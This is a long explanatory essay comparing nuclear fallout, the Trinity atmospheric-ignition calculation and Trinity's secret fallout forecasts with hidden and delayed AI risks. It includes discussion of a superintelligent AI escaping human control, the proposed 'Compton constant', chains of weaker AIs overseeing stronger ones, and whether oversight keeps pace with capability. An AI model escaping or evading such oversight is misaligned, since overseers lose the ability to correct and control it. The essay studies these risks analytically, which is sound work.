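# Nuclear fallout as an analogy for the hidden and delayed risks of AI

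## Fallout, structural risk and the analogy between them

Nuclear fallout consists of radioactive particles that a nuclear explosion lifts into the air and that later settle on the ground, in water and in food. Between 1945 and 1980 five countries set off about 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, with a combined energy equal to 440 million tons of TNT. By the early 1960s fallout had left traces everywhere on Earth, as Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land of the US National Cancer Institute wrote in American Scientist (2006). Most of the people who breathed and ate this material could not notice it. The cancers it caused appeared years later and looked like other cancers. Some officials and companies knew about the contamination long before the public did.

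People who write about artificial intelligence often draw on nuclear history, usually on the bomb as a weapon. Fallout suggests a different worry, that AI may do slow, diffuse harm that is hard to trace to its source and that most people will notice late. Whether the comparison holds depends on how fallout works and how it injures people.

### How an explosion makes fallout

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. The lighter atoms left over, called fission products, are mostly radioactive. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), the US government's handbook on the subject, gives their weight as only about 2 ounces (57 grams) per kiloton of fission yield and describes them as a mixture of more than 300 isotopes (varieties of an element that differ in nuclear mass).

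What happens to those 2 ounces depends largely on the height of the explosion. A fireball near the ground draws up earth and dust as it rises. As it cools, the vaporised fission products condense onto the soil grains, some of them still molten, forming radioactive grit from less than a thousandth of a millimetre to several millimetres across. A fireball high in the air takes up no appreciable soil, so its vapours condense into particles of at most about 0.02 millimetres, many of which hardly fall. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs exploded this high and produced very little fallout.

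Particle size then determines where the material lands. The largest grains drop near the explosion almost at once. Smaller ones take hours to fall, and the wind may carry them hundreds of miles. The very smallest can circle the Earth many times until rain or snow brings them down. Glasstone and Dolan call fallout "early" if it lands within 24 hours and "delayed" if it lands later, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary. When a bomb explodes on land, about 40 to 70 per cent of the radioactivity comes down early. After a high air burst, nearly all of it is delayed. Debris in the lower atmosphere takes up to several months to descend, but debris in the stratosphere can stay for a few years because there is little moisture to wash it out. Rain also makes the pattern patchy, so a "hot spot" may be far downwind of cleaner ground.

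*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that fallout heavy enough to threaten health immediately will generally be visible as a thin layer of dust. The usual description of fallout as invisible fits the lighter fallout that travels far, which poses no immediate danger.

### Why most of the radioactivity fades and some does not

The half-life of a radioactive substance is the time in which half of it decays. If a substance has half-life *T*, the fraction 2^(−*t*/*T*) of it remains after a time *t*. Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8 days, so after 80 days (ten half-lives) about a thousandth of it remains.

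The radiation from a mixture of hundreds of isotopes takes longer and longer to halve, because the short-lived isotopes that supply most of it at first are also the first to disappear. Glasstone and Dolan give a rule of thumb for early fallout that each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion cuts the radiation tenfold. If the radiation level is 1,000 units one hour after the explosion, it will be about 100 at 7 hours, 10 at 49 hours (two days) and 1 at 343 hours (two weeks). The level falls roughly as *t*^(−1.2), because 7^1.2 is close to 10. The rule is accurate to within about 25 per cent for the first two weeks and to within a factor of two for about six months, after which radiation falls faster than the rule predicts. The rule also assumes that no fallout arrives or washes away in the meantime, so Glasstone and Dolan tell planners to keep measuring.

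Long-lived isotopes, by contrast, contribute little to the early readings, because each atom is unlikely to decay on any given day, but they last. The two that matter most are strontium-90, with a half-life of about 28 years, and caesium-137, with one of about 30. Every 1,000 fissions eventually leave 30 to 40 atoms of strontium-90 and 50 to 60 of caesium-137. Both descend from gases (krypton and xenon), which cannot condense until they have decayed into other elements. By then the larger grains have begun to drop out of the cloud, so the strontium and caesium end up on the small particles that travel furthest. Debris that reaches the stratosphere stays there until the short-lived isotopes have decayed, leaving the long-lived ones to fall.

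Delayed fallout is therefore weak and long-lasting, and it reaches people mainly through food. But it fades over time. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Radioactive Fallout From Nuclear Weapons Testing*, very little of the radioactivity from the tests of the 1950s and 1960s is still detectable.

### Dose, radiation sickness and late cancers

Dose is the radiation energy that a body or organ absorbs per kilogram of tissue, measured in grays (one gray is one joule per kilogram). The sievert also accounts for the radiation's biological effect, but the two units are practically equal for the gamma and beta radiation of fallout. Rocks and cosmic rays give a person roughly a thousandth of a gray per year from outside the body, and a whole-body CT scan gives 15 to 20 thousandths.

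Large doses and small ones do different kinds of damage. A dose above about 0.7 gray to most of the body within minutes causes acute radiation syndrome, or radiation sickness, according to *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, a fact sheet for doctors from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Nausea and vomiting start within minutes to days. The patient may then feel well for anything from a few hours to several weeks while the stem cells in the bone marrow die, and infection and bleeding follow. The dose that kills half of those exposed within 60 days is between 2.5 and 5 gray. The harm from a large dose therefore becomes apparent within days or weeks rather than decades.

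Cancer caused by radiation takes years to appear because a cell and its descendants must collect several mutations before disease results, as RERF's *Late Effects on Survivors* explains. (RERF, the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, is the joint Japanese and American institute that follows the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.) The time between an exposure and the point at which its harm becomes detectable is called latency. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) dates the first excess deaths from leukaemia to about two years after the bombings and the peak to six to eight years. The excess of solid cancers, meaning tumours in organs such as the lung or stomach, began after about ten years.

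Recognising an excess takes longer still. *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*, a 2025 review, recounts that the first big mortality report on the survivors, in 1962, confirmed the leukaemia deaths but found no other effect of radiation on death rates. The follow-up reports of 1964 and 1965 did find extra deaths from solid cancer, but by then nearly twenty years had passed since the exposure, and the survivors were one of the most closely studied populations in the world. They had also received their radiation mainly in a single burst from the bombs. According to *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects*, a 2017 review of low-level radiation, a dose of 1 gray raises deaths from solid cancer by 50 per cent and quadruples deaths from leukaemia.

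Most people under a fallout cloud received far less than that, and the harm to them is hard to detect statistically. According to EPA's *Radiation Health Effects*, about 40 per cent of Americans will get a cancer diagnosis at some point, and a single dose of 100 millisieverts adds roughly one percentage point. If 10,000 people each received that dose, about 4,000 would get cancer anyway, and the radiation would add about 100 cases. But chance alone moves the 4,000 up or down by about 50, so the excess is only twice the random variation, even with a perfectly known baseline. At a tenth of the dose, it takes about a million people to reach the same ratio.

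That last step assumes that risk stays proportional to dose even at the lowest doses. Regulators call this the linear no-threshold model, and the EPA bases its limits on it. Some opponents of the model believe that low doses are good for people. The physicist Frank von Hippel complains that the US government's scepticism about regulation is giving this fringe theory visibility (von Hippel (2026), in *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences*). The dispute is hard to end partly because, given the arithmetic above, very few studies are big enough to test the model directly at such doses.

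A harm can be undetectable in this sense and still be large. According to an estimate in American Scientist, external radiation from fallout will eventually cause about 22,000 cancers among Americans alive in 1952, half of them fatal. The same people will have about 60 million cancers from other causes, and doctors cannot tell which cases fallout caused.

### Structural risk

Discussions of AI risk long divided the dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, for instance to produce fake videos for political disruption. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, which is the bad user or the faulty system. They proposed a third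 perspective, which they called structural. It concerns how a technology changes people's environment and incentives, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

Their test for a structural cause is whether the risk would have been much the same if one person had behaved better, for example if a malicious user had had a change of heart or an engineer had been more careful. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

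Their best example is a crash in early 2018, in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make it a plain accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the next team would have faced the same pressures. AI can also create structural pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that if AI made it easier to track another country's nuclear missiles, governments might feel pushed to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the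 fighting.

The idea has since become a standard part of the field, though its meaning has shifted somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which arise from widespread deployment. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe but adds a condition about speed. It defines structural harms as ones that no human or AI intends and that build up slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The 2019 article has no such condition, and a nuclear crisis with structural causes can be over in an afternoon.

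Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk can be applied to fallout, though they do not discuss it. A bomb tested by the people meant to have it produces fallout even when it works as designed, so fallout is ordinarily the result of neither accident nor misuse. A more scrupulous weapons designer would have changed little, because two superpowers were racing each other and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran US nuclear weapons development from 1947, also judged its safety.

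Being structural and being hidden are separate properties, though. An arms race is structural but visible to everyone, while a factory that dumps poison in a river at night does hidden harm for which one culprit is to blame. Fallout was both structural and hidden, which makes it easy to assume that an AI risk with one property also has the other.

### The analogy as an argument

Popular comparisons between AI and the bomb tend to omit fallout. Axios' *The dire lessons of the first nuclear bomb test*, published in 2020 for the test's 75th anniversary, used the test to warn that scientists cannot fully predict what they bring into the world, and focused on an explosion far bigger than expected. Arrowsmith Press' essay *The Sky Did Not Burn* argues that the bomb's horror was plain to see, which made treaties possible, whereas AI arrives as a child's tutor or a scheduling assistant. The blast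 was plain to see, but strontium-90 in food was not, so nuclear weapons also caused the kind of quiet harm that the essay finds only in AI.

Reconstructed as an argument, the fallout analogy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear weapons, a powerful technology, had harmful effects that their makers could not see, did not look for or did not disclose.
2. AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that made those effects hard to see or easy to conceal.
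3. So people will recognise some of AI's harms late.

Archives and measurements can settle premise 1, case by case. Premise 2 carries most of the weight, and it is contested. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the differences between the two technologies matter more than the similarities, because dozens of firms in several countries develop AI and its spread is much harder to stop. That is a good objection to copying nuclear arms control. It does less damage here, since the number of developers has little to do with whether a harm is slow or hard to trace. (If anything, more sources make tracing harder.)

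The relevant points of comparison are closer to those that Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, identify in harms that build up through everyday use of AI. These harms involve no striking event. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but a user's slow loss of confidence in their own judgement leaves no comparable record. Their causes are also hard to separate. If someone grows more isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both. The harms are also hard to measure, because researchers must first choose an outcome, a period and a baseline. Li and colleagues draw their comparison with social media, but radiation epidemiologists would recognise the same difficulties in their own work.

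Epidemiologists, however, could detect fallout with a radiation meter years before the first cancers appeared, and could add up the dose across isotopes and years. AI has no equivalent of the gray, the unit of absorbed radiation dose. The nearest candidate might be hours of use, but Li and colleagues warn that time spent online is by itself an incomplete guide to risk, since the same exposure affects different people differently. The analogy fails on this point because AI's slow harms are harder to find than fallout's were.

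Selection is also a problem. Anyone who collects only cases in which a technology had a hidden harm will conclude that technologies have hidden harms. Fallout's history also includes a feared harm that has not been found. People correctly expected radiation to do late damage, but they misjudged which kind to fear most. Their earliest health worry about fallout was genetic damage to the children of exposed people. Scientists have looked for this for decades, and Kamiya and colleagues report no elevated risk to date in the survivors' offspring.

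The argument therefore gives a reason to look for hidden harms from AI, and Conclusion 3 is plausible if it claims no more than that. Li and colleagues treat their own analogy the same way, using social media to suggest mechanisms to investigate in AI but not as proof of whether AI has the same effects. The fact that nobody can see a particular AI harm yet is not evidence that it is real.

### Three things "hidden" can mean

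Premise 1 has an "or" in it, and a lot depends on which part is true in a given case.

Sometimes nobody foresees the harm, including the makers of the technology, so honesty would not have helped. The remedy is research and broad monitoring, including measurements that have no obvious purpose at the time.

In other cases people foresaw the harm but played it down. They judged it small, unlikely or worth the risk, often under pressure to do so. The Uber engineers are an example, since they understood the purpose of an emergency brake. More research does little good if its readers have reasons to discount it. It would help to have someone with different incentives judge the risk.

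Another possibility is that some people knew of the danger and kept it from others. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, an advocacy group, argues that the AEC learned of fallout hot spots with the first atomic test and knew of the danger of contaminated milk during most of the years of testing in Nevada. It concludes that much of the exposure of American children was avoidable. If so, the science was already good enough to prevent much of that exposure, but the AEC didn't disclose what it knew.

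Fallout supports the claim that powerful technologies have effects nobody can predict only where its harms were unforeseen. Where officials covered up the harms, it supports nearly the opposite claim, that the effects were predictable, somebody had predicted or measured them, and the failure was political. Writers who cite fallout as proof that AI will surprise everybody may be relying on a case that did not surprise the experts. One episode can also go through more than one stage, as when officials dismiss a danger, then measure it, then classify the measurements.

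### What to ask of each episode

Five questions help to tell these situations apart and to judge how much any one episode says about AI.

- What did people foresee, and who were they? A warning in a secret memo and a warning in a newspaper are different facts, even when the words are the same.
- Who could detect the harm? Sometimes this took only a photographic film or a Geiger counter. Sometimes it took a cancer registry and a million people.
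- How long did public recognition take? Part of any delay is biological latency, which no policy can shorten. The rest is the time that passed between someone's knowing and everyone's knowing.
- Who bore the harm, and did they have any say? The answer often explains the length of the delay, because the people with the instruments and the people with the exposure were seldom the same.
- What ended the exposure? Atmospheric testing stopped partly because the public objected to involuntary exposure: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave it up by treaty in 1963, and China carried out the last such test in 1980. Even then the dose went on arriving, from debris still in the stratosphere and isotopes already in the soil. In 2006, by the estimate in American Scientist, only about half of the cancers that fallout would cause had yet appeared.

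## The 1940s calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

Three years before the first nuclear explosion, physicists in the American bomb project asked whether a bomb might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. They correctly concluded that it would not. Writers on AI cite the episode both as a model of caution and as an example of recklessness, and they often get the facts wrong.

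### Teller's question

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among them, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. He asked what would happen to the air, which is mostly nitrogen, if that heat could ignite a vessel of deuterium (heavy hydrogen).

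Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview that the science journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. Teller later had Konopinski do the calculation more thoroughly at Los Alamos.

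Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on the subject in 1943. The report people read today, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first nuclear test. That date has since caused a lot of confusion.

### Energy gained against energy lost

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether fusion could spread through air as a fire spreads, by heating its surroundings enough to ignite them. In a region of air that a bomb had made hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the reaction could spread only if fusion supplied energy faster than the region lost it. They calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and compared them.

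On the gain side they concentrated on nitrogen, because oxygen and the rare gases in air are more stable and would yield little energy. The reaction they feared most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus (an alpha particle) and releases 17.7 MeV. (The MeV, a million electronvolts, is the usual unit of energy for single nuclei. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200.) The rate of gain is proportional to

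*N* × *σv* × 17.7 MeV,

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and *σ* is the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to the other. The product *σv* is an average over all the speeds in the hot gas. They also checked hydrogen, in case an explosion at sea filled the air with steam, and found that it would add little.

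The heated air loses energy as radiation. At these temperatures, atoms separate into bare nuclei and free electrons. The nuclei pass energy to the electrons, and the electrons radiate whenever a nucleus bends their path. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is so transparent to it that the energy escapes. For each temperature of the nuclei, the paper finds the temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it, and uses that to calculate the rate of loss.

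Several of these quantities were uncertain in 1946, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overestimates the danger wherever there was doubt. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the paper sets *σ* at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), roughly the full size of the nuclei, as if every sufficiently hard collision led to fusion. The nearest available measurements, of neutrons striking nitrogen, peaked at about an eighth of a barn, and later work suggests that the true value for two nitrogen nuclei never exceeds 1 barn. The paper also assumes that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV, though some would release less, and its first estimate assumes that the products deposit all their energy on the spot.

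Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, ran into the thousands at lower temperatures but fell as the air got hotter. Just beyond 10 MeV it was only about 1.6, which the paper acknowledged was disquieting.

The historian Alex Wellerstein points out, in a comment printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), that the ratio applies at a temperature far beyond that of any weapon the physicists were contemplating. That temperature, 10 MeV, is more than 100 billion degrees, while the inside of a fission bomb reaches tens of millions. The ratio therefore does not mean that the bomb came within 60 per cent of destroying the world, though it is easy to misread that way.

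The volume of air that would have to be heated is a further obstacle. The alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they give up their energy, so they would escape from a smaller hot region and the reaction would die out. A sphere of that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and giving each of them just 10 MeV takes 4 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium yields about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every atom splits, so the bomb would have to fission some 800,000 kilograms even if all the energy went into heating the air. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, which raises the figure to 80 million kilograms, compared with roughly one kilogram fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

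A hydrogen bomb would waste less of its energy as radiation, so they regarded it as the more dangerous case, but it would still need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. A fireball that large also loses energy when escaping light collides with hot electrons and takes energy from them (the inverse Compton effect, named after the same Arthur Compton). They expected this to stop any spreading reaction within a few hundred metres.

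### The authors' reservations

The report's abstract calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but its last page allows for a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself. The report describes its argument as complicated and the experimental basis as unsatisfactory, and it calls for more work.

They also wrote that radioactive contamination of the atmosphere "might become catastrophic on a world-wide scale". They were referring to a nitrogen reaction that starts and then dies out within a few hundred metres, which by their own argument no planned bomb could bring about, so the sentence is not an early warning about fallout. Contamination by ordinary bombs came up at Los Alamos seven months later, when Reines (1947) estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many explosions it would take.

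Before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the ignition calculation from first principles. In 1951 the group reached essentially the same conclusion. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the ocean would require twenty times as much deuterium as it contains and a bomb of at least 20 million megatons, about 45,000 times the combined energy of all the atmospheric tests.

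### The record and the legend

The best-known figure for the risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton for the magazine *American Weekly*. Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Later sources give different figures. Horgan puts it at one in three million, and a 2025 paper on AI oversight puts it at 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is ninety times Horgan's figure.

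No one seems to have calculated such a probability. The 1946 report doesn't include one, because it compares two rates of energy flow. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so Compton kept worrying after the physicists who did them had stopped.

Enrico Fermi offered bets at the Trinity test on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe remembered it as a joke to relieve the tension. But James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was so startled by the length of the flash that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

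In the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, the title character takes the problem to Albert Einstein, who had no part in the project. The director, Christopher Nolan, has said that he replaced Compton with someone the audience would recognise. Wellerstein thinks the film otherwise makes it reasonably clear that the scientists did not expect the atmosphere to ignite.

Accounts differ on how firmly the physicists had settled the matter by July 1945. Bethe said it was "absolutely clear" before the test, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* takes the same view. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the question after answering it for decades and played down how much concern there had been. A letter Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 partly supports Wellerstein. In it, Teller said the risk had been greater at the first test because their conclusions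 then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. But Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, and it suited him to contrast past doubts with present certainty.

Most likely, the physicists had good reasons to rule out ignition before Trinity and wrote down the fullest surviving version of those reasons afterwards. Popular accounts err in both directions. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) dates the report to six months before the test, while the activist John LaForge, in *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), describes scientists who knowingly gambled with all life on Earth.

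### How AI writers use the story

In 2020, Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave a statement for an Axios article on the Trinity anniversary. He said that by one account Fermi had put the chance of ignition as high as 10 per cent, and that the calculations showing why this was impossible came only after the test. He wanted careful risk assessments to be done in advance for technologies such as AI in missile warning systems.

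Matheny's advice is sound, but the history is wrong. Bethe did his calculation three years before the test, so the episode is a precedent for that advice.

The comparison came up again on 28 July 2026 in the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies. The letter urges the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). By early August, it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026).

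Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote that the main danger was an arms race with China. He said Manhattan Project scientists thought a bomb might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but "chose to run a test detonation anyways", and he feared that governments racing to build AI would take excessive risks in the same way.

A reply on the forum LessWrong in August went through the physics and corrected him. It argued that Teller did raise the alarm, but his colleagues had ruled out the danger before the test, so nobody set off the bomb while unsure whether it would end the world. The element was also nitrogen, not oxygen. The reply is right in substance, but it treats the probability as zero and relies mostly on the 1946 report, which is more guarded and can't show exactly what the physicists knew a year earlier.

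Zhao's worry about arms races does not depend on the anecdote. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes a version of the same problem from the real history in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Compton recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But if Teller had been right, a secret German bomb could have ignited the air too, so an American decision to stop would not have removed the danger. The German minister Albert Speer later recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and getting no final answer.

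Ord accepts that the calculation came first but still thinks it wasn't good enough. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed it, and the people who did it wanted the bomb to work. He would have liked a separate team to analyse the problem and a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead. He also notes that the same laboratory later got the yield of a hydrogen bomb wrong by a factor of three because its scientists wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. He argues that if such errors happen more than once in a hundred calculations, one calculation is weak protection for the whole world. The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* disagrees, calling it admirable that scientists in a wartime race checked at all.

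Ord's criticism of the procedure is hard to answer. His error rate is less persuasive, because it doesn't account for the size of the margin. A mistake of a factor of three would wipe out a safety factor of 1.6, but it would matter little against a shortfall of 80 million. A process that nobody had thought of could have mattered, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open the possibility of a "less simple" kind of burning. An independent team is most useful for catching that kind of mistake.

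### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to produce a number like the one in Buck's article. He and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the idea in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. They call the story behind the name apocryphal. They propose to estimate the constant by studying how often weaker AI systems successfully supervise stronger ones, in a chain that leads up to the most powerful.

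The constant covers a single attempt at such oversight. If attempts recur at intervals of length *τ*, each fails independently with probability *p*, and any failure is permanent, the probability of still being in control after a time *t* is

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*).

If each attempt has a 1 per cent probability of failure and there is one attempt a month, the chance of still being in control after ten years, or 120 attempts, is 0.99¹²⁰, about 30 per cent. With Compton's figure of three in a million, it would be above 99.9 per cent. Trinity's physicists were asking whether a physical process could happen at all, so the risk would not have accumulated in this way over more tests of similar bombs.

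Tegmark told the Guardian, in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, that it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". According to PC Gamer, he estimates the danger at 90 per cent and believes that a figure agreed on by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures. A risk that high would be a clear problem even without a precise figure, but people need a reason to believe the estimate, and in the 1940s that reason came from physics.

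### Whether AI has a theory to calculate with

Bethe and Konopinski could answer Teller's question because much of the physics was already settled. Energy is conserved, so they could add up the gains and losses. They understood the electrical repulsion between nuclei very well. Where they lacked a measurement, the size of the nucleus gave them a sensible upper limit. They also knew exactly what failure would mean, which was energy gains larger than losses.

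*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) contains the closest parallel in AI, a model of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed the open letter, compared this to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". In the basic model, growth runs away if the returns to research labour, *λ*, exceed the rate at which further progress gets harder, *β*. This closely resembles Teller's question. A second equation describes oversight, which receives a fixed share of the AI labour and has its own *λ* and *β*, so one can ask whether the ratio of oversight to capability rises or falls.

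But the safety factor of 1946 was a ratio of two energies, and everyone agreed on how to measure energy. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* states that using the ratio of oversight to capability as a measure of safety is an assumption, and that researchers still need to measure the exponents for oversight. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the 2 barns, a worst case that nature cannot exceed.

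The theory of AI oversight is still unfinished. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says researchers can work to quantify how reliable chains of AI overseers are, and warns that some leading techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight protocols in production.

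AI researchers have one advantage over Bethe, which is that they can experiment on weaker models first, whereas nobody could test atmospheric ignition on a smaller scale. But extrapolating to stronger models is difficult, and nitrogen was easier to study in this respect because it reacts the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In another comment on the open letter, Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can check how an AI behaves now, but not yet whether it "will keep behaving well when it matters". He concluded that until this changes, the world needs the option of slowing down together. That seems a better lesson to draw from the 1940s than a demand for a number, because a Compton constant calculated today would depend mostly on the assumptions of the people calculating it.

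Even a good calculation covers only the risk being calculated. Leading physicists showed that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere, but the test then dropped fallout on the people of New Mexico, a danger the ignition work did not address. Existing theory let the physicists settle the ignition question by calculation, but they had no comparable theory for the cancers that small doses of radiation would cause. A Compton constant would have the same limitation. It would measure the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, and a company could report a very low one while its products did slow damage that nobody had included in the calculation.

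## Trinity: fallout that was predicted, measured and kept secret

The physicists who calculated that a bomb would not ignite the air did not settle what would fall from the cloud afterwards. Others at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, studied that question, and by the time the Trinity device exploded on 16 July 1945, its planners had a written forecast of radioactive dust on nearby towns. They also had a team of radiation monitors and a false press release to explain an evacuation, but no plan to tell the residents the truth.

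### What the planners knew

The earliest warning of fallout came in March 1940, five years before the test, in a memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain. The memorandum persuaded officials that a uranium bomb was feasible. *Trinity* (Tucker and Alvarez, 2019) quotes its passages on radioactivity. Frisch and Peierls expected the wind to spread radioactive material so far that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, and they thought this might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They also wanted an organisation to measure the extent of the danger area and warn people to keep out.

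Los Alamos got some evidence of its own on 7 May 1945, when it rehearsed the test with 108 tons of conventional explosive. Technicians had threaded tubes of dissolved radioactive material through the pile to see where it would go. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, found that 98 per cent of it rose with the cloud, and he later concluded that very little was likely to reach the ground. More worryingly, the physicist Herbert Anderson noticed that pulverised earth carried most of the radioactivity, and that the finest grains were three times as radioactive as the larger ones. The real bomb would sit on a tower only 100 feet (30 metres) high, so its fireball would draw up a great deal of earth.

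On 16 June Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, two Los Alamos scientists, warned in a memorandum of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on towns near the site and force their evacuation. They estimated that a person there could receive about 22 roentgens in the hours after the explosion. The roentgen (R) was the unit then used for X-rays and gamma rays, and 1 R of gamma rays gives the body roughly a hundredth of a gray. The safety standard was 0.1 R a day, so 22 R was more than seven months' allowance. They suggested covering the ground with crushed rock, concrete slurry and a film of oil to keep the dust down. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute in Washington, has published the memorandum with other declassified papers on the test.

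Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people believed the forecast, but that they didn't ignore it either. What happened next fits his account. About three weeks before the test, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wrote that even on the most extreme assumptions no community would receive a serious dose. Hempelmann and his deputy, James Nolan, answered the memorandum by saying that serious harm in the towns was less likely than Hirschfelder and Magee thought, but still possible. Historians disagree about whether the two doctors were downplaying the danger.

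Nolan took a safety plan to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project (the wartime bomb programme). By Nolan's account, Groves asked whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the sensationalist newspaper chain. Groves cared above all about secrecy, and an evacuation would attract reporters. Groves relented when Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, pointed out that the government might face lawsuits.

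The fear of lawsuits also shaped the monitoring. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history based on Los Alamos records, reports that monitors were told to write down their readings by hand and sign them, because a court would want the originals. Only Joseph Hoffman, the physicist who led them, could order an evacuation. Near the hamlet of Bingham, 144 soldiers waited with 140 vehicles and enough supplies for 450 people for two days. The monitoring covered only radiation from outside the body, and nobody planned to measure the fallout that residents would breathe, eat or drink.

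The safety plan advised project staff to accept no more than 5 R in one exposure. The thresholds for evacuating residents were much higher. About a week before the test, Oppenheimer approved evacuation if a person's total reached 60 to 100 R. On 14 July the doctors settled on a limit of 75 R over two weeks, about fifty times what the ordinary standard allowed, and raised the highest reading they considered safe to 15 R an hour. These two limits were not very consistent. If radiation drops tenfold with each sevenfold increase in time, someone who stayed outdoors after a reading of 15 R an hour three hours after the explosion would receive nearly 140 R over the next two weeks. Time indoors would lower the total, but the doctors left little margin.

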